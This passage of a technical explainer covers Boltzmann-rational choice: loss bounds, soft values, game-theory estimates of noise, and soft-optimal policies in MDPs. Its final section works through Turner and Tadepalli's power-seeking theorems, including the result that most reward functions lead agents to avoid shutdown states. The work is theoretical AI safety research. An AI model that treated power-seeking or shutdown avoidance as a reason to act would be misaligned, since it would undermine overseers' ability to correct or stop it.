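This is the variance of the options' expected utilities, weighted by how often the agent picks each one. It doesn't include the spread of prizes within a gamble. A variance can't be negative, so M never falls as β rises. In the example at T = 1, the variance is 0.44, so raising β from 1 to 1.1 adds about 0.04 to M. Pitis also gives a version for agents that plan many steps ahead and maximise reward plus T times the entropy of their choices. In any finite environment where such an agent discounts later rewards, the reward it actually collects never falls as β rises.

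A second result limits how much the noise can cost. The Boltzmann rule maximises expected utility plus T times entropy, so it must score at least as well on that measure as always picking the best option, which has no entropy. This means that

M + T·H(P) ≥ max EU

and the agent's loss against the best option is at most T·H(P). The entropy of a choice among n options is at most ln n, so

max EU − M ≤ T ln n

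In the example at T = 1, the loss is 0.36 and the bound is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. At T = 10 the bound is 11, which is too loose to be useful, since even an agent that chose uniformly at random would lose only 1.33 on average. The bound is most useful when T is small compared with the differences between options. It holds however bad the worst options are, because the agent chooses terrible options so rarely that they add little to the expected loss.

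Losses can accumulate if the agent acts repeatedly. The planning agent above has n actions available at each step and a discount factor of γ, so a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its value. Pitis gives a bound of T ln n/(1 − γ) on this agent's loss. With four actions and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 139T, compared with 1.4T for a single choice.

### When many poor options outweigh a good one

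The ln n in the bound reflects the fact that the agent can be drawn away from the best option by sheer numbers. Soft values make this precise. For a set of options A, the soft value S(A) is T times the logarithm of the options' summed weights. The probability that the agent picks something from A is proportional to that sum, which equals exp(S(A)/T). If B is another set with no options in common with A, then

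ln( P(A) / P(B) ) = (S(A) − S(B)) / T

This is the log-odds formula for single options, with soft value in place of expected utility. In the example at T = 1, the sure 2 and the sure 0 together have a soft value of 2.13. The gamble is worth 3, so the log-odds of choosing it are 0.87 and the probability is 71%, as before.

The soft value of a set is at least the value of its best option and exceeds it by at most T ln n. It reaches the upper limit when all n options are equally good, as the ten paraphrases were, so n copies of an option have the same soft value as a single copy improved by T ln n.

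Suppose one option is better than each of n rivals by 10T. The agent picks it more than 99.99% of the time if there is only one rival. With n rivals, the log-odds in its favour are 10 − ln n, which reaches zero when n is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The agent then picks the best option only half the time, and with ten times as many rivals it does so 9% of the time.

The transition can be abrupt. If the good option has a utility of 10 and each of 22,000 rivals has a utility of 0, the agent's expected utility is only 0.07 at T = 2, but 5 at T = 1 and almost exactly 10 at T = 0.5. Lowering the temperature slightly gains this agent almost nothing until the temperature gets close to 1, where the agent is about as likely to choose the good option as all the rivals combined.

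Overcoming an advantage of 100T would take e¹⁰⁰ rival options, or about 3 × 10⁴³. There can be that many if the options are whole plans, because 145 yes-or-no decisions can be combined in even more ways. Whether all these plans should count as separate options is the same problem as with the buses and the paraphrases. Many of them may lead to the same outcome lottery, and listing each lottery only once then removes most of the rivals.

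### Estimating the temperature in games

Economists have estimated the parameter from experiments in which people play simple games for money. In a game, how good an action is depends on what the other player does, and the other player is noisy too. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proposed a solution called a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player responds noisily to the other's actual choice probabilities. In the logit version, both players follow the Boltzmann rule. As the noise goes to zero, the solution approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone.

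The economist Jack Ochs ran an experiment in 1995 that shows why the noise matters. One player chose up or down and the other chose left or right. The up-down player earned X points if the choices were up and left, and 1 point if they were down and right. Otherwise, the left-right player earned 1 point. Ochs set X to 1, 4 or 9 in different games. Sixteen people played each game, keeping the same role for 56 to 64 rounds against random opponents. The points were lottery tickets for a cash prize, a method meant to make people value points in proportion to their number.

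In the Nash equilibrium, the up-down player chooses up half the time whatever X is, because any other frequency would give the opponent a reason to always pick the same side. The opponent chooses right with probability X/(X + 1), or 50%, 80% and 90% in the three games. But people chose up more often when it paid more. The logit equilibrium predicts this, since the Boltzmann rule makes the probability of up rise with its expected payoff.

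Goeree and colleagues fitted the model to Ochs's data and estimated its error parameter μ, which plays the role of T, at 0.66. The fitted model exaggerated the effect of X, so they added risk aversion by making the utility of a payoff x proportional to x to the power 1 − r, apart from a constant. The estimates became r = 0.42 and μ = 0.010. Part of the drop in μ may come from the units, because they rescaled utilities when they added risk aversion. A third model, in which players misjudge probabilities instead, fitted about as well with μ = 0.47. The estimated noise therefore depends heavily on the modeller's other assumptions.

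Goeree and colleagues also fitted the version with risk aversion to a new game, in which each player had a safe and a risky option, and to games from an experiment by McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber in 2000.

| Games | Risk aversion, r | Error, μ |
|---|---|---|
| Ochs's three games | 0.42 | 0.010 |
| The safe-or-risky game | 0.44 | 0.150 |
| McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's four games | 0.43 | 0.042 |

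Risk aversion is almost the same in every row, while the error parameter μ varies by a factor of 15. Goeree and colleagues suspect that this variation comes from differences in payoff scales, participants and procedures, and note that measuring payoffs in pennies instead of dollars would make μ 100 times higher. It would be unwise to use a value of μ from one of these experiments as a general measure of human rationality.

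The safe-or-risky game also shows that noise can't account for every departure from the Nash prediction. The left-right player's risky option was "right", and the 34 participants who played that role chose it only 35% of the time. Goeree and colleagues prove that if players care only about expected money, no amount of noise can bring that rate below 50%. If the rate were below 50%, the opponent would take the risky option more than half the time, because it pays best against a player who plays safe. But "right" pays best against an opponent who takes risks, so the left-right player would then choose it more than half the time, which contradicts the assumption. Risk aversion can produce the observed pattern.

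This proof assumes that the errors don't favour either option in advance. Such assumptions matter a lot. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) shows that the general form of quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any behaviour in any game of this type, even under strong restrictions on the errors. A good fit is evidence for the model only if the modeller has restricted the errors enough that the model could have failed to fit.

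McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber directly tested whether T stays fixed when the stakes change. In one pair of games, they multiplied the up-down player's payoffs by four and left the opponent's alone. If people value money in proportion to its amount, this is equivalent to dividing that player's T by four, so the player should have responded more sharply. There was no clear effect. The share of "up" ranged from 57% to 69% across the sessions with lower stakes and from 57% to 62% across those with higher stakes. Goeree and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion, which almost exactly offsets the effect of higher stakes in their fitted model. But the results would look much the same if T had risen in proportion to the stakes. In that case, an estimate from small stakes would greatly overstate how reliable people are at large ones.

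### Notation

Authors use different letters for the parameter, and sometimes the same letter for a quantity and its reciprocal. Goeree and colleagues' μ is a temperature, whereas β usually stands for the inverse temperature. But the paper that introduced direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on people's comparisons, uses β for the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model, so a higher value keeps the model closer to its starting point. Pitis points out that this is the reciprocal of the usual β. The "temperature" setting of a language model is different because it divides the model's raw scores for the next word, which may not be utilities.

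Turner and Tadepalli use both conventions in one appendix. Their definition of Boltzmann rationality divides expected utility by T, but a later passage multiplies it by T, which would make a high-temperature agent nearly maximise it. The slip doesn't affect their theorem, which covers every positive T. When the value matters, readers can check a paper's convention by setting the parameter close to zero. If the agent almost always takes the best option, the parameter is a temperature, and if it chooses almost uniformly at random, the parameter is an inverse temperature.

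## How is choosing among outcomes related to a softmax policy?

So far the agent has made a single choice from a fixed menu. An agent that acts over time makes a series of choices. It could apply the Boltzmann rule once to pick a complete plan and then carry it out without error, or it could apply the rule to each action as it goes. These two methods can produce very different behaviour even with the same utilities and temperature.

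### Actions and their values

Researchers usually model such an agent's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define an MDP by its states, its actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward for each step, a discount factor γ, a horizon (the number of steps, which may be infinite) and a set of transition probabilities. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, regardless of what happened earlier. The environment is deterministic if each action in a given state has only one possible next state, and stochastic otherwise.

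A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that occurs. Its return is the sum of its discounted rewards. If all the reward comes at the end and γ = 1, the return is the utility of the final outcome.

To apply the Boltzmann rule to a single action, we need a number for how good the action is, and this depends on what the agent does afterwards. The optimal action value Q*(s, a) assumes that the agent makes the best choice at every later step:

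Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state, and E averages over the possible next states.

### Where the noise can enter

There are three main variants:

- (a) The one-draw agent considers all its complete plans, or the outcome lotteries that they lead to, and draws one with probability proportional to exp(EU/T). It then carries out the plan exactly. A complete plan says what to do in every situation that the plan itself could lead to.
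- (b) The plain softmax policy chooses afresh at every step, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)/T). Its action values assume perfect play from the next step on, although the agent will be just as noisy then as it is now.
- (c) The soft-optimal policy also chooses afresh at every step, but its action values take its later randomness into account.

Turner and Tadepalli's agent is of the first kind. Their example is a simplified game of Pac-Man with three possible endings, where a ghost eats the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. They suppose the agent somehow picks one of these endings at random and brings it about. The individual turns in the maze don't affect which ending it picks.

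The action values of the soft-optimal policy come from the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = T ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/T)

The second line is the soft value of the set of actions available in s. If the process has a fixed end, we can solve the equation by working backwards from the last step. The policy then takes each action with probability exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/T). Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey point out in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010) that replacing the soft maximum in V with an ordinary maximum turns this procedure into value iteration, the standard algorithm for finding an optimal policy. All three agents become maximisers as T approaches zero.

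### A tree with ten endings

Suppose an agent can stop now and get a utility of 1, or continue and then choose one of nine outcomes that are also worth 1 each. There is no discounting.

The one-draw agent chooses among ten outcomes of equal value, so it stops with probability 0.1. The plain softmax policy compares two actions, each leading to a utility of 1 under perfect play, so it stops with probability 0.5. The soft-optimal policy values the second choice at T ln(9 exp(1/T)), which is 1 + T ln 9. This exceeds the value of stopping by T ln 9, so the odds of continuing are exp(T ln 9 / T), or 9 to 1, and the agent stops with probability 0.1. T cancels in each calculation, so these probabilities are the same at any temperature.

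*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives a similar example with roads. Three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. A model that chooses among whole routes gives each a probability of one third. A softmax over optimal action values gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each, because the driver first picks a road out of A and then, if it is the shared one, picks between the two routes that use it. The split can differ on the way back from B to A, although the routes are the same.

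Under the plain softmax policy, the most likely route may not be the best one. The separate route remains the most likely of the three until it is worse than the others by T ln 2, or about 0.69T. The policy satisfies IIA at each junction but not for whole routes, since the odds between the separate route and one of the others depend on whether the third route is open.

Ziebart and colleagues tested both models on taxi trips in Pittsburgh, using GPS data from 25 drivers over 12 weeks. They fitted weights for features such as turns and road types, then predicted the routes of 7,403 held-out trips. The most likely route under the whole-route model matched 78.8% of the distance drivers actually travelled, compared with 77.3% for the softmax over action values. This difference is small, but the whole-route model also gave the drivers' routes a higher average log-probability (−6.85 against −7.91),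 which made a typical route about 2.9 times as likely as under the other model. These results support the whole-route model for drivers who know a city well, but they are weaker evidence about agents that can't see all their options in advance.

### The option premium

We can rewrite the soft value of a state as

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a) + T·H(π)

where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s and H(π) is the entropy of these probabilities. The first term is what the agent expects from its choice, and Pitis calls the second the option premium. In the tree, the nine-way choice has a premium of T ln 9, or about 2.2T. At T = 1, the soft-optimal agent values reaching that choice at 3.2, although nothing there is worth more than 1.

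This is the extra value that Pitis attributes to choosing rather than having a choice imposed. A draw by someone else from the nine outcomes would be worth 1 to the agent, because the soft Bellman equation takes only an average over chance events. The agent assigns the other 2.2 to making the choice.

Whether the premium reflects a real benefit depends on what the noise is. Economists derived the soft Bellman equation decades before it appeared in reinforcement learning, and Pitis cites John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines. In that derivation, the noise consists of Gumbel shocks to the actions' values, which the agent sees just before it acts. Such an agent is better off with nine options than with one, because the largest of nine shocks is on average T ln 9 higher than a single shock.

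If the noise is error, extra options bring no such benefit and can do harm. Suppose one of the nine later outcomes is worth 1 and the other eight are worth 0. The table shows the results at T = 1 and includes a fourth agent, which applies the softmax at every step but sets the value of continuing to the average utility it expects to get, given its own later mistakes.

| Agent | Probability of stopping | Expected utility |
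|---|---|---|
| One-draw agent | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Plain softmax policy | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Soft-optimal policy | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Softmax policy that counts its later mistakes as losses | 0.68 | 0.76 |

So an agent following the soft-optimal policy anticipates its later randomness but doesn't guard against it. It continues 80% of the time because the eight worthless outcomes raise the soft value of continuing, and it then usually ends up with nothing. An agent that anticipated its mistakes and wanted to avoid them would take the sure 1 more often.

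### Why the one-draw and soft-optimal agents agree

The one-draw agent and the soft-optimal policy have the same probabilities in both versions of the tree. This holds in any deterministic environment without discounting, if the one-draw agent chooses among whole paths.

To see why, multiply the soft-optimal policy's action probabilities along a path. Each step contributes a factor of exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/T). Since the next state s′ is certain, Q(s, a) equals R(s, a) + V(s′), and the factor becomes

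exp((R(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s))/T)

The next step's factor contains −V(s′), which cancels the +V(s′) in this one. After all the cancellations, only the rewards and the value of the starting state s₀ remain:

P(path) = exp((total reward − V(s₀))/T)

V(s₀) is the same for every path, so the probability of a path is proportional to exp(total reward / T). Drawing the whole path at the outset gives the same distribution over paths as drawing one action at a time.

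The agreement is about paths, but Turner and Tadepalli's agent chooses among outcome lotteries. If all nine later branches of the tree led to a single outcome, an agent choosing from a list of lotteries would have only two options and would stop half the time. The soft-optimal policy would still stop 10% of the time, because it weights each of the nine paths to that outcome separately. A result about choices among lotteries therefore applies directly to soft-optimal policies only where each outcome has a single path.

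The one-draw agent and the soft-optimal policy also differ when rewards are discounted. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the nine later outcomes are worth 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so that each still has a discounted value of 1 at the start. The one-draw agent stops 10% of the time, as before. The soft-optimal policy stops about 12% of the time, because the discount also reduces the premium, from T ln 9 to 0.9 T ln 9. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows that a discount factor is equivalent to a chance of 1 − γ at each step that the process ends with no further reward, so a discounted deterministic environment is in effect a stochastic one.

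### Acting as if one controlled luck

There are two natural ways to extend the single draw to a stochastic environment, and neither agrees with the soft-optimal policy in general.

One is to keep drawing whole trajectories. Since chance now affects what happens, each trajectory gets a weight equal to the probability of its chance events multiplied by the exponential of its return divided by T. Levine shows that the action values of the resulting policy satisfy

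Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + T ln E[exp(V(s′)/T)]

where the soft Bellman equation would have the plain average E[V(s′)]. The exponential magnifies the best of the possible next states, so that state dominates the result even if it is unlikely.

This is the mistake of exponentiating before averaging, which made the agent in the opening example risk-seeking. At T = 1, the coin flip between 6 and 0 has a value of 5.31 under this formula, so the agent would choose it over a guaranteed 5 more often than not. The agent is also almost insensitive to how bad the bad outcome is. Replacing the prize of 0 with a catastrophe worth −100 lowers the gamble's expected utility to −47, but its value under the formula falls only from 5.309 to 5.307.

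Levine explains that this assumes the agent controls both its actions and the environment, with a penalty for making the environment depart from its true probabilities. In the example, the weighted trajectories that include the gamble have the coin landing on 6 about 99.8% of the time. An agent that could influence the coin would sensibly remove the bad result. A real agent can't do this, and Levine warns that policies of this kind can lead to disastrous outcomes. He corrects the problem by fixing the transition probabilities at their true values and letting only the policy vary, which gives the soft Bellman equation.

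Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey reach the same equation by starting from an agent that may know how likely each future state is, but not which one will occur until it has acted. They therefore measure randomness by causal entropy, which adds up the uncertainty of each action given only what has happened so far. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a whole trajectory is the sum of the causal entropy of the actions and the entropy of the environment's transitions. An agent with a bonus for the total would be drawn to actions with uncertain results. It would value a coin flip between two equally good outcomes above either of them, even though it has no say in how the coin lands. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the environment's contribution "bonus entropy", which the causal version removes. In a deterministic environment the transitions have no entropy, so the two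 measures are the same.

### Drawing a plan for every contingency

The other way to extend the single draw is Turner and Tadepalli's definition, in which the agent weights each plan by its expected utility. This agent doesn't overestimate its luck, because it averages over chance before exponentiating. But its policy differs from the soft-optimal one whenever chance determines which choices it will face later.

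Suppose that stopping is again worth 1. If the agent continues, a coin flip sends it to one of two rooms, each with three outcomes worth 1. A complete plan specifies an outcome for each room, so 3 × 3 = 9 plans involve continuing, and the one-draw agent stops with probability 0.1. Under the soft-optimal policy, each room is worth 1 + T ln 3, so the odds in favour of continuing are 3 to 1 and the agent stops with probability 0.25. The one-draw agent stops less often because it counts every combination of choices across the two rooms, even though it will enter only one room.

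It also chooses more randomly in unlikely situations. A mistake in a situation that arises with probability p lowers the plan's expected utility by only p times the utility lost in that situation, so the agent chooses what to do there as if its temperature were T/p. Suppose it has a 1% chance of facing an emergency in which one response is worth 10 and the other is worth 0. At T = 1, its plan contains the wrong response 48% of the time. Both step-by-step policies decide after the emergency has arisen, when the full 10 is at stake, and choose wrongly in about one emergency in 22,000.

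This seems to seriously limit the one-draw agent as a model of a system that can reconsider as events unfold. The one-draw agent is a more plausible model of a system that commits to its contingency plans in advance and spends little effort on the unlikely ones.

### A policy that persists

In all of these variants, the agent makes a new random draw at each step or each run. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) instead models an agent that draws an entire policy once, with a probability density proportional to exp(J(π)/T), where J(π) is the policy's expected return, and then keeps using it. The paper's example is a person who can walk to work by three routes and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is better. If the person draws a new route every morning, B is still the best guess for the fifth day regardless of the first four, but if they drew a policy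 once and kept it, A is now much more likely. In Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook together, the paper's model predicted people's actions far more accurately than ordinary Boltzmann rationality, and about as well as a model trained by imitation on much more human data.

Their model resembles the one-draw agent, but it draws a policy instead of a path. A policy covers every state, including those the agent will never reach, and it may randomise. In the ten-ending tree, every policy has an expected return of 1, so none is favoured over another. If the starting distribution over policies treats the actions alike, the agent's first action is "stop" with probability 1/2. Even in a deterministic environment, then, the agreement between drawing once and acting step by step depends on whether the agent draws a path or a policy.

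### Which methods use which variant

Boltzmann exploration is usually closest to the plain softmax policy. The agent applies the exponential rule to its current estimates of the action values. In Q-learning, a common algorithm, these are estimates of Q*, so they are calculated as if the agent will stop exploring from the next step on. This is reasonable if the designer plans to lower the temperature later.

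Soft actor-critic, which Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018, approximates the soft-optimal policy. One neural network estimates the soft action values and another learns a policy that fits them. The algorithm is popular for robot control, where actions such as motor commands vary continuously, so the agent has to integrate over them instead of summing over a list. Pitis points out that this requires choosing how to measure the space of actions. If the engineers recorded motor commands on a logarithmic scale, equal intervals would cover different ranges of commands, and the same reward and temperature would produce a different policy. This is a continuous version of the problem with the buses and the paraphrases.

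Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, has more than one variant. The 2008 version models the agent as drawing whole paths at random. For stochastic environments, Ziebart and colleagues had to assume that chance has only a limited effect on behaviour. The 2010 version removed this assumption by using causal entropy and the soft-optimal policy. As *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes, the two versions are identical when transitions are deterministic. The softmax over action values that Ziebart and colleagues outperformed on the taxi data came from earlier Bayesian work on the same problem.

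### When the soft equation has no solution

The soft Bellman equation has exactly one solution at every temperature when the discount factor γ is below 1, but it may have none without discounting. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) observe that when a process can go on indefinitely, the sum over paths can be infinite even if every step has a negative reward.

For example, suppose an agent can leave for a reward of 0 or wander on in either of two directions for a reward of −1, after which it faces the same choice again. A maximiser leaves at once. Each further step doubles the number of paths but multiplies the weight of each by exp(−1/T), so the total weight is finite only if 2 exp(−1/T) is less than 1, or T is below about 1.44. At higher temperatures, the choice of two directions adds T ln 2 to the value of each step, which is more than the 1 that the step subtracts, so the value of wandering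 has no upper limit.

Pitis gives an example with a more unusual kind of discounting, in which the discount factor depends on the action and can exceed 1, as it might for an investment that increases the importance of later rewards. There is a single state with two actions. The safe action has a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.5. The risky action has a reward of −25 and a discount factor of 2. The best policy is always to play safe, which is worth 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20. The soft equation for this state is

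V = T ln( exp((10 + 0.5V)/T) + exp((−25 + 2V)/T) )

At T = 2, it has a solution close to the optimum, with V ≈ 20.4, and the agent takes the risky action about 10% of the time. But Pitis shows that no finite solution exists when β is below (1/5) ln(27/4) ≈ 0.38, or at temperatures above about 2.6.

As the temperature rises toward the threshold, the probability of the risky action approaches one third and the average discount factor approaches ⅔ × 0.5 + ⅓ × 2 = 1, at which point later rewards no longer fade on average. A maximiser avoids this problem because it never takes the risky action, but a Boltzmann-rational agent gives every action some probability. Pitis rules out the example with a further axiom, horizon continuity, which requires the far future to stop mattering eventually under every policy. Always taking the risky action would violate this axiom because the weight of the future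 would double at each step.

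## Do the power-seeking theorems hold for Boltzmann-rational agents?

The theorems hold at every temperature for the one-draw agent, which makes a single choice among outcome lotteries and then carries it out. The proof relies on so little of the Boltzmann rule that it also covers agents that try to minimise utility. The proof developed from an earlier result about maximisers, which precisely defines "power" and the claim that "most" goals make power worth seeking.

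### Power as average optimal value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They work with Markov decision processes that have finitely many states, and a goal is a reward function R that gives each state a number. The optimal value V*(s) is the highest discounted return that any policy can get from state s, so it measures how well an agent in s can achieve one particular goal. To measure power, they average over goals:

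POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control its current state. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted sum of future rewards into a weighted average, which keeps power finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In a terminal state, which the agent can never leave, it gets the same random reward forever, so its power is 1/2. If it can instead move to any of k states in one step and stay there, it can get the highest of k random rewards, so its power is k/(k + 1), which is 2/3 for two states, 3/4 for three and 0.999 for 999.

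One action seeks more power than another if the states it leads to have more power on average. Such models often represent shutdown as a terminal state, so with these random rewards, an action that leads to shutdown seeks less power than one that keeps several states reachable.

However, the ranking of states by power depends on the distribution of goals. If the only goal considered is to be shut down, no state has more power than the shutdown state. For a general result, Turner and colleagues needed a comparison that doesn't depend on one choice of distribution.

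### Counting goals in an orbit

The power-seeking theorems compare each reward function with its own permutations. The orbit of a reward function contains every reward function that assigns the same numbers to the states in any order. One action is optimal over another for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions make the first action strictly better than the second as make it strictly worse. The same definition works for distributions over reward functions, so it also covers an observer who is unsure of the agent's reward function.

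The main results require one set of options to contain a relabelled copy of another. If every option the agent has from state s′ has a counterpart among its options from state s, then s has at least as much power as s′ for most distributions of rewards. Under a similar condition on two actions, the one that keeps more options open is optimal for most reward functions.

Those conditions are hard to satisfy exactly, since the two sets of options have to match step by step. The requirements are looser for an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, because only the states or cycles where it can settle matter. If such an agent could settle in several states, then for any one of them, most reward functions make it optimal to settle somewhere else. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent can't leave, so Turner and colleagues conclude that these agents tend to avoid it.

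The optimal action can still be the one that leads to less power. In one of their examples with random rewards, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first action is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most reward functions.

They illustrate the result with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. In one position, going left leads to immediate death, a terminal state, while the other directions leave thousands of possible endings open. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises long-run average reward therefore doesn't go left, even though few of these functions resemble the game's actual score.

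In Turner and Tadepalli's simplified version, the only endings are the ghost, the cherry and the apple. Suppose their utilities are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Across the six possible orders, the ghost gets 10 twice, 5 twice and 0 twice. A maximiser chooses the ghost, and dies, only when the ghost gets 10, so it survives in the other four.

We can also get this count by swapping utilities. If a utility function makes death the best ending, swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. So each utility function that leads to death has two partners that lead to survival, and no two functions share a partner. Critics dispute what such a count implies about a particular agent. Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them.

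### Retargetable choices

The swapping argument works even if the agent doesn't always choose the best option, because swapping the utilities also moves the agent's choice. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable if permuting its parameter can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

Let θ be the parameter, which could be a utility function, and let p(X | θ) be the probability that the procedure selects something from a set X. The procedure is retargetable from set A to set B if a single permutation turns every θ that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A.

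A stronger version of the definition requires n permutations, each of which turns every parameter in the orbit that makes A more likely into one that makes B more likely. The new parameters must all be different, and the procedure must be able to accept them. Each parameter that makes A more likely then leads to n separate ones that make B more likely, so each orbit contains at least n times as many parameters that make B more likely as parameters that make A more likely.

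The parameter doesn't have to be a utility function. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death if it is 1 and survival otherwise. This procedure is retargetable because swapping 1 with any other number changes death to survival, so five of the six settings lead to survival. Picking one of the three endings at random is trivially retargetable, because survival is more likely for every parameter. A procedure that chooses death whatever its parameter isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

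### Copies of a set

For an agent that chooses among outcome lotteries by their expected utilities, the number n comes from the structure of its menu. Set B contains n copies of set A if there are n ways of relabelling the outcomes that meet these conditions:

- Each relabelling only swaps outcomes in pairs, so applying it twice restores the original labels.
- Each relabelling turns A into a part of B, which is one of the copies.
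- Each relabelling leaves the other copies unchanged.

The relabellings must also leave the menu as a whole unchanged. In the Pac-Man example, A contains death, and B contains the cherry and the apple. Swapping death with the cherry turns A into a set containing only the cherry and leaves the apple in place. Swapping death with the apple turns A into a set containing only the apple and leaves the cherry in place. B therefore contains two copies of A, so n is 2.

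Even if B has more members than A, a maximiser may choose from A under most permutations of the utilities. Suppose A's only member gives outcome x with certainty, and B contains two gambles between outcomes y and z, one with a 70% chance of y and the other with a 70% chance of z. No relabelling turns a certain outcome into a gamble, so B contains no copy of A. If the utilities are 10, 9 and 0 in some order, a maximiser takes x when it is worth 10, and also when it is worth 9, because the better gamble is then worth only 7. It therefore chooses from A in four of the six permutations.

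When the condition holds, the number of copies can be very large. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player starts in one room of a temple. Suppose an agent chooses which screen it will see after 1,000 steps and then reaches it. Far more screens require leaving the first room than don't, because they can show other rooms, scores and collections of items. Here n is the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. At least n times as many permuted reward functions make a maximiser leave the room as make it stay. This confirms a conjecture by Turner and colleagues that larger sets of options produce proportionally stronger tendencies.

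### The proof for Boltzmann choice

Suppose B contains n copies of A, called B₁ to Bₙ, and write φᵢ for the relabelling that swaps A with Bᵢ. The agent has a menu C and a temperature T. With utility function u, it selects something from a set X with probability

p(X | u) = Σ exp(EU(x)/T) / Σ exp(EU(c)/T)

where the upper sum runs over the lotteries x in X and the lower sum over the lotteries c in C. Turner and Tadepalli's proof uses two facts about this formula.

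One is that relabelling the outcomes and the utilities together changes nothing. Suppose a lottery gives a 70% chance of the cherry, and we swap the labels of the cherry and the ghost. The lottery now gives a 70% chance of the ghost, but the ghost has also taken over the cherry's utility, so the expected utility is the same. The menu is the same too, so both sums keep their values:

p(φᵢX | φᵢu) = p(X | u)

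The other fact is that a set is always at least as likely as any of its subsets, because adding a lottery to X adds a positive term to the upper sum.

Now take a utility function u that makes A more likely than B. For each relabelling,

p(B | φᵢu) ≥ p(Bᵢ | φᵢu) = p(A | u) > p(B | u) ≥ p(Bᵢ | u) = p(A | φᵢu)

The two "≥" signs hold because Bᵢ is part of B. The two equalities hold because φᵢ swaps A with Bᵢ, and the strict inequality in the middle is the assumption about u. Together, these steps imply that φᵢu makes B more likely than A. So each utility function that makes A more likely gives n utility functions that make B more likely.

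We still have to check that we haven't counted any of these functions twice. A single relabelling can't turn two different utility functions into the same one, because applying it again would recover both originals. Suppose, then, that two different relabellings produce the same function w, so that φᵢu = φⱼv = w, where u and v both make A more likely than B. Since φᵢ leaves Bⱼ unchanged,

p(Bⱼ | w) = p(Bⱼ | u) ≤ p(B | u) < p(A | u) = p(Bᵢ | w)

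This makes Bⱼ less likely than Bᵢ under w. But the same steps starting from v make Bᵢ less likely than Bⱼ, which is a contradiction. The n functions are therefore all different for every starting function, and each orbit contains at least n times as many utility functions that make B more likely as make A more likely.

The proof works at any positive temperature because neither fact depends on T. But it shows only which set is more likely under each utility function, not how much more likely, and the size of that difference depends heavily on T.

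### What the temperature changes

Turner and Tadepalli calculate the probabilities for the Pac-Man example at T = 1. The agent survives with a probability of about 0.007 if the ghost is worth 10, 0.993 if it is worth 5, and almost 1 if it is worth 0. The table extends the calculation to other temperatures. Each column of survival probabilities covers two of the six permutations, because swapping the two fruits' utilities doesn't change the probability of survival.

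| Temperature | Survival if the ghost is worth 10 | If it is worth 5 | If it is worth 0 | Permutations that make survival more likely than death | Average survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (maximiser) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 6 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 4 of 6 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 0.335 | 0.755 | 0.910 | 4 of 6 | 2/3 |
| 20 | 0.581 | 0.674 | 0.746 | 6 of 6 | 2/3 |
| 100 | 0.650 | 0.667 | 0.683 | 6 of 6 | 2/3 |

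Somewhere between T = 5 and T = 20, survival becomes more likely than death even for an agent that likes death best. The two are equally likely when the weight of the ghost equals the combined weight of the fruit:

exp(10/T) = exp(5/T) + 1

If we write y for exp(5/T), this becomes y² = y + 1, whose positive solution is about 1.618. The threshold is therefore T = 5/ln 1.618, or about 10.4. When T is above this threshold, all six permutations make survival more likely.

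The average probability of survival, shown in the last column, is exactly 2/3 at every temperature. Noise therefore doesn't strengthen the average tendency to survive, even though the number of utility assignments that favor survival rises from four of six to all six. The ghost, the cherry and the apple must have the same average probability, because the orbit contains every way of assigning the three utilities to them. The agent always picks one of the three, so that average is 1/3. Survival covers two of the three endings, which gives it an average of 2/3.

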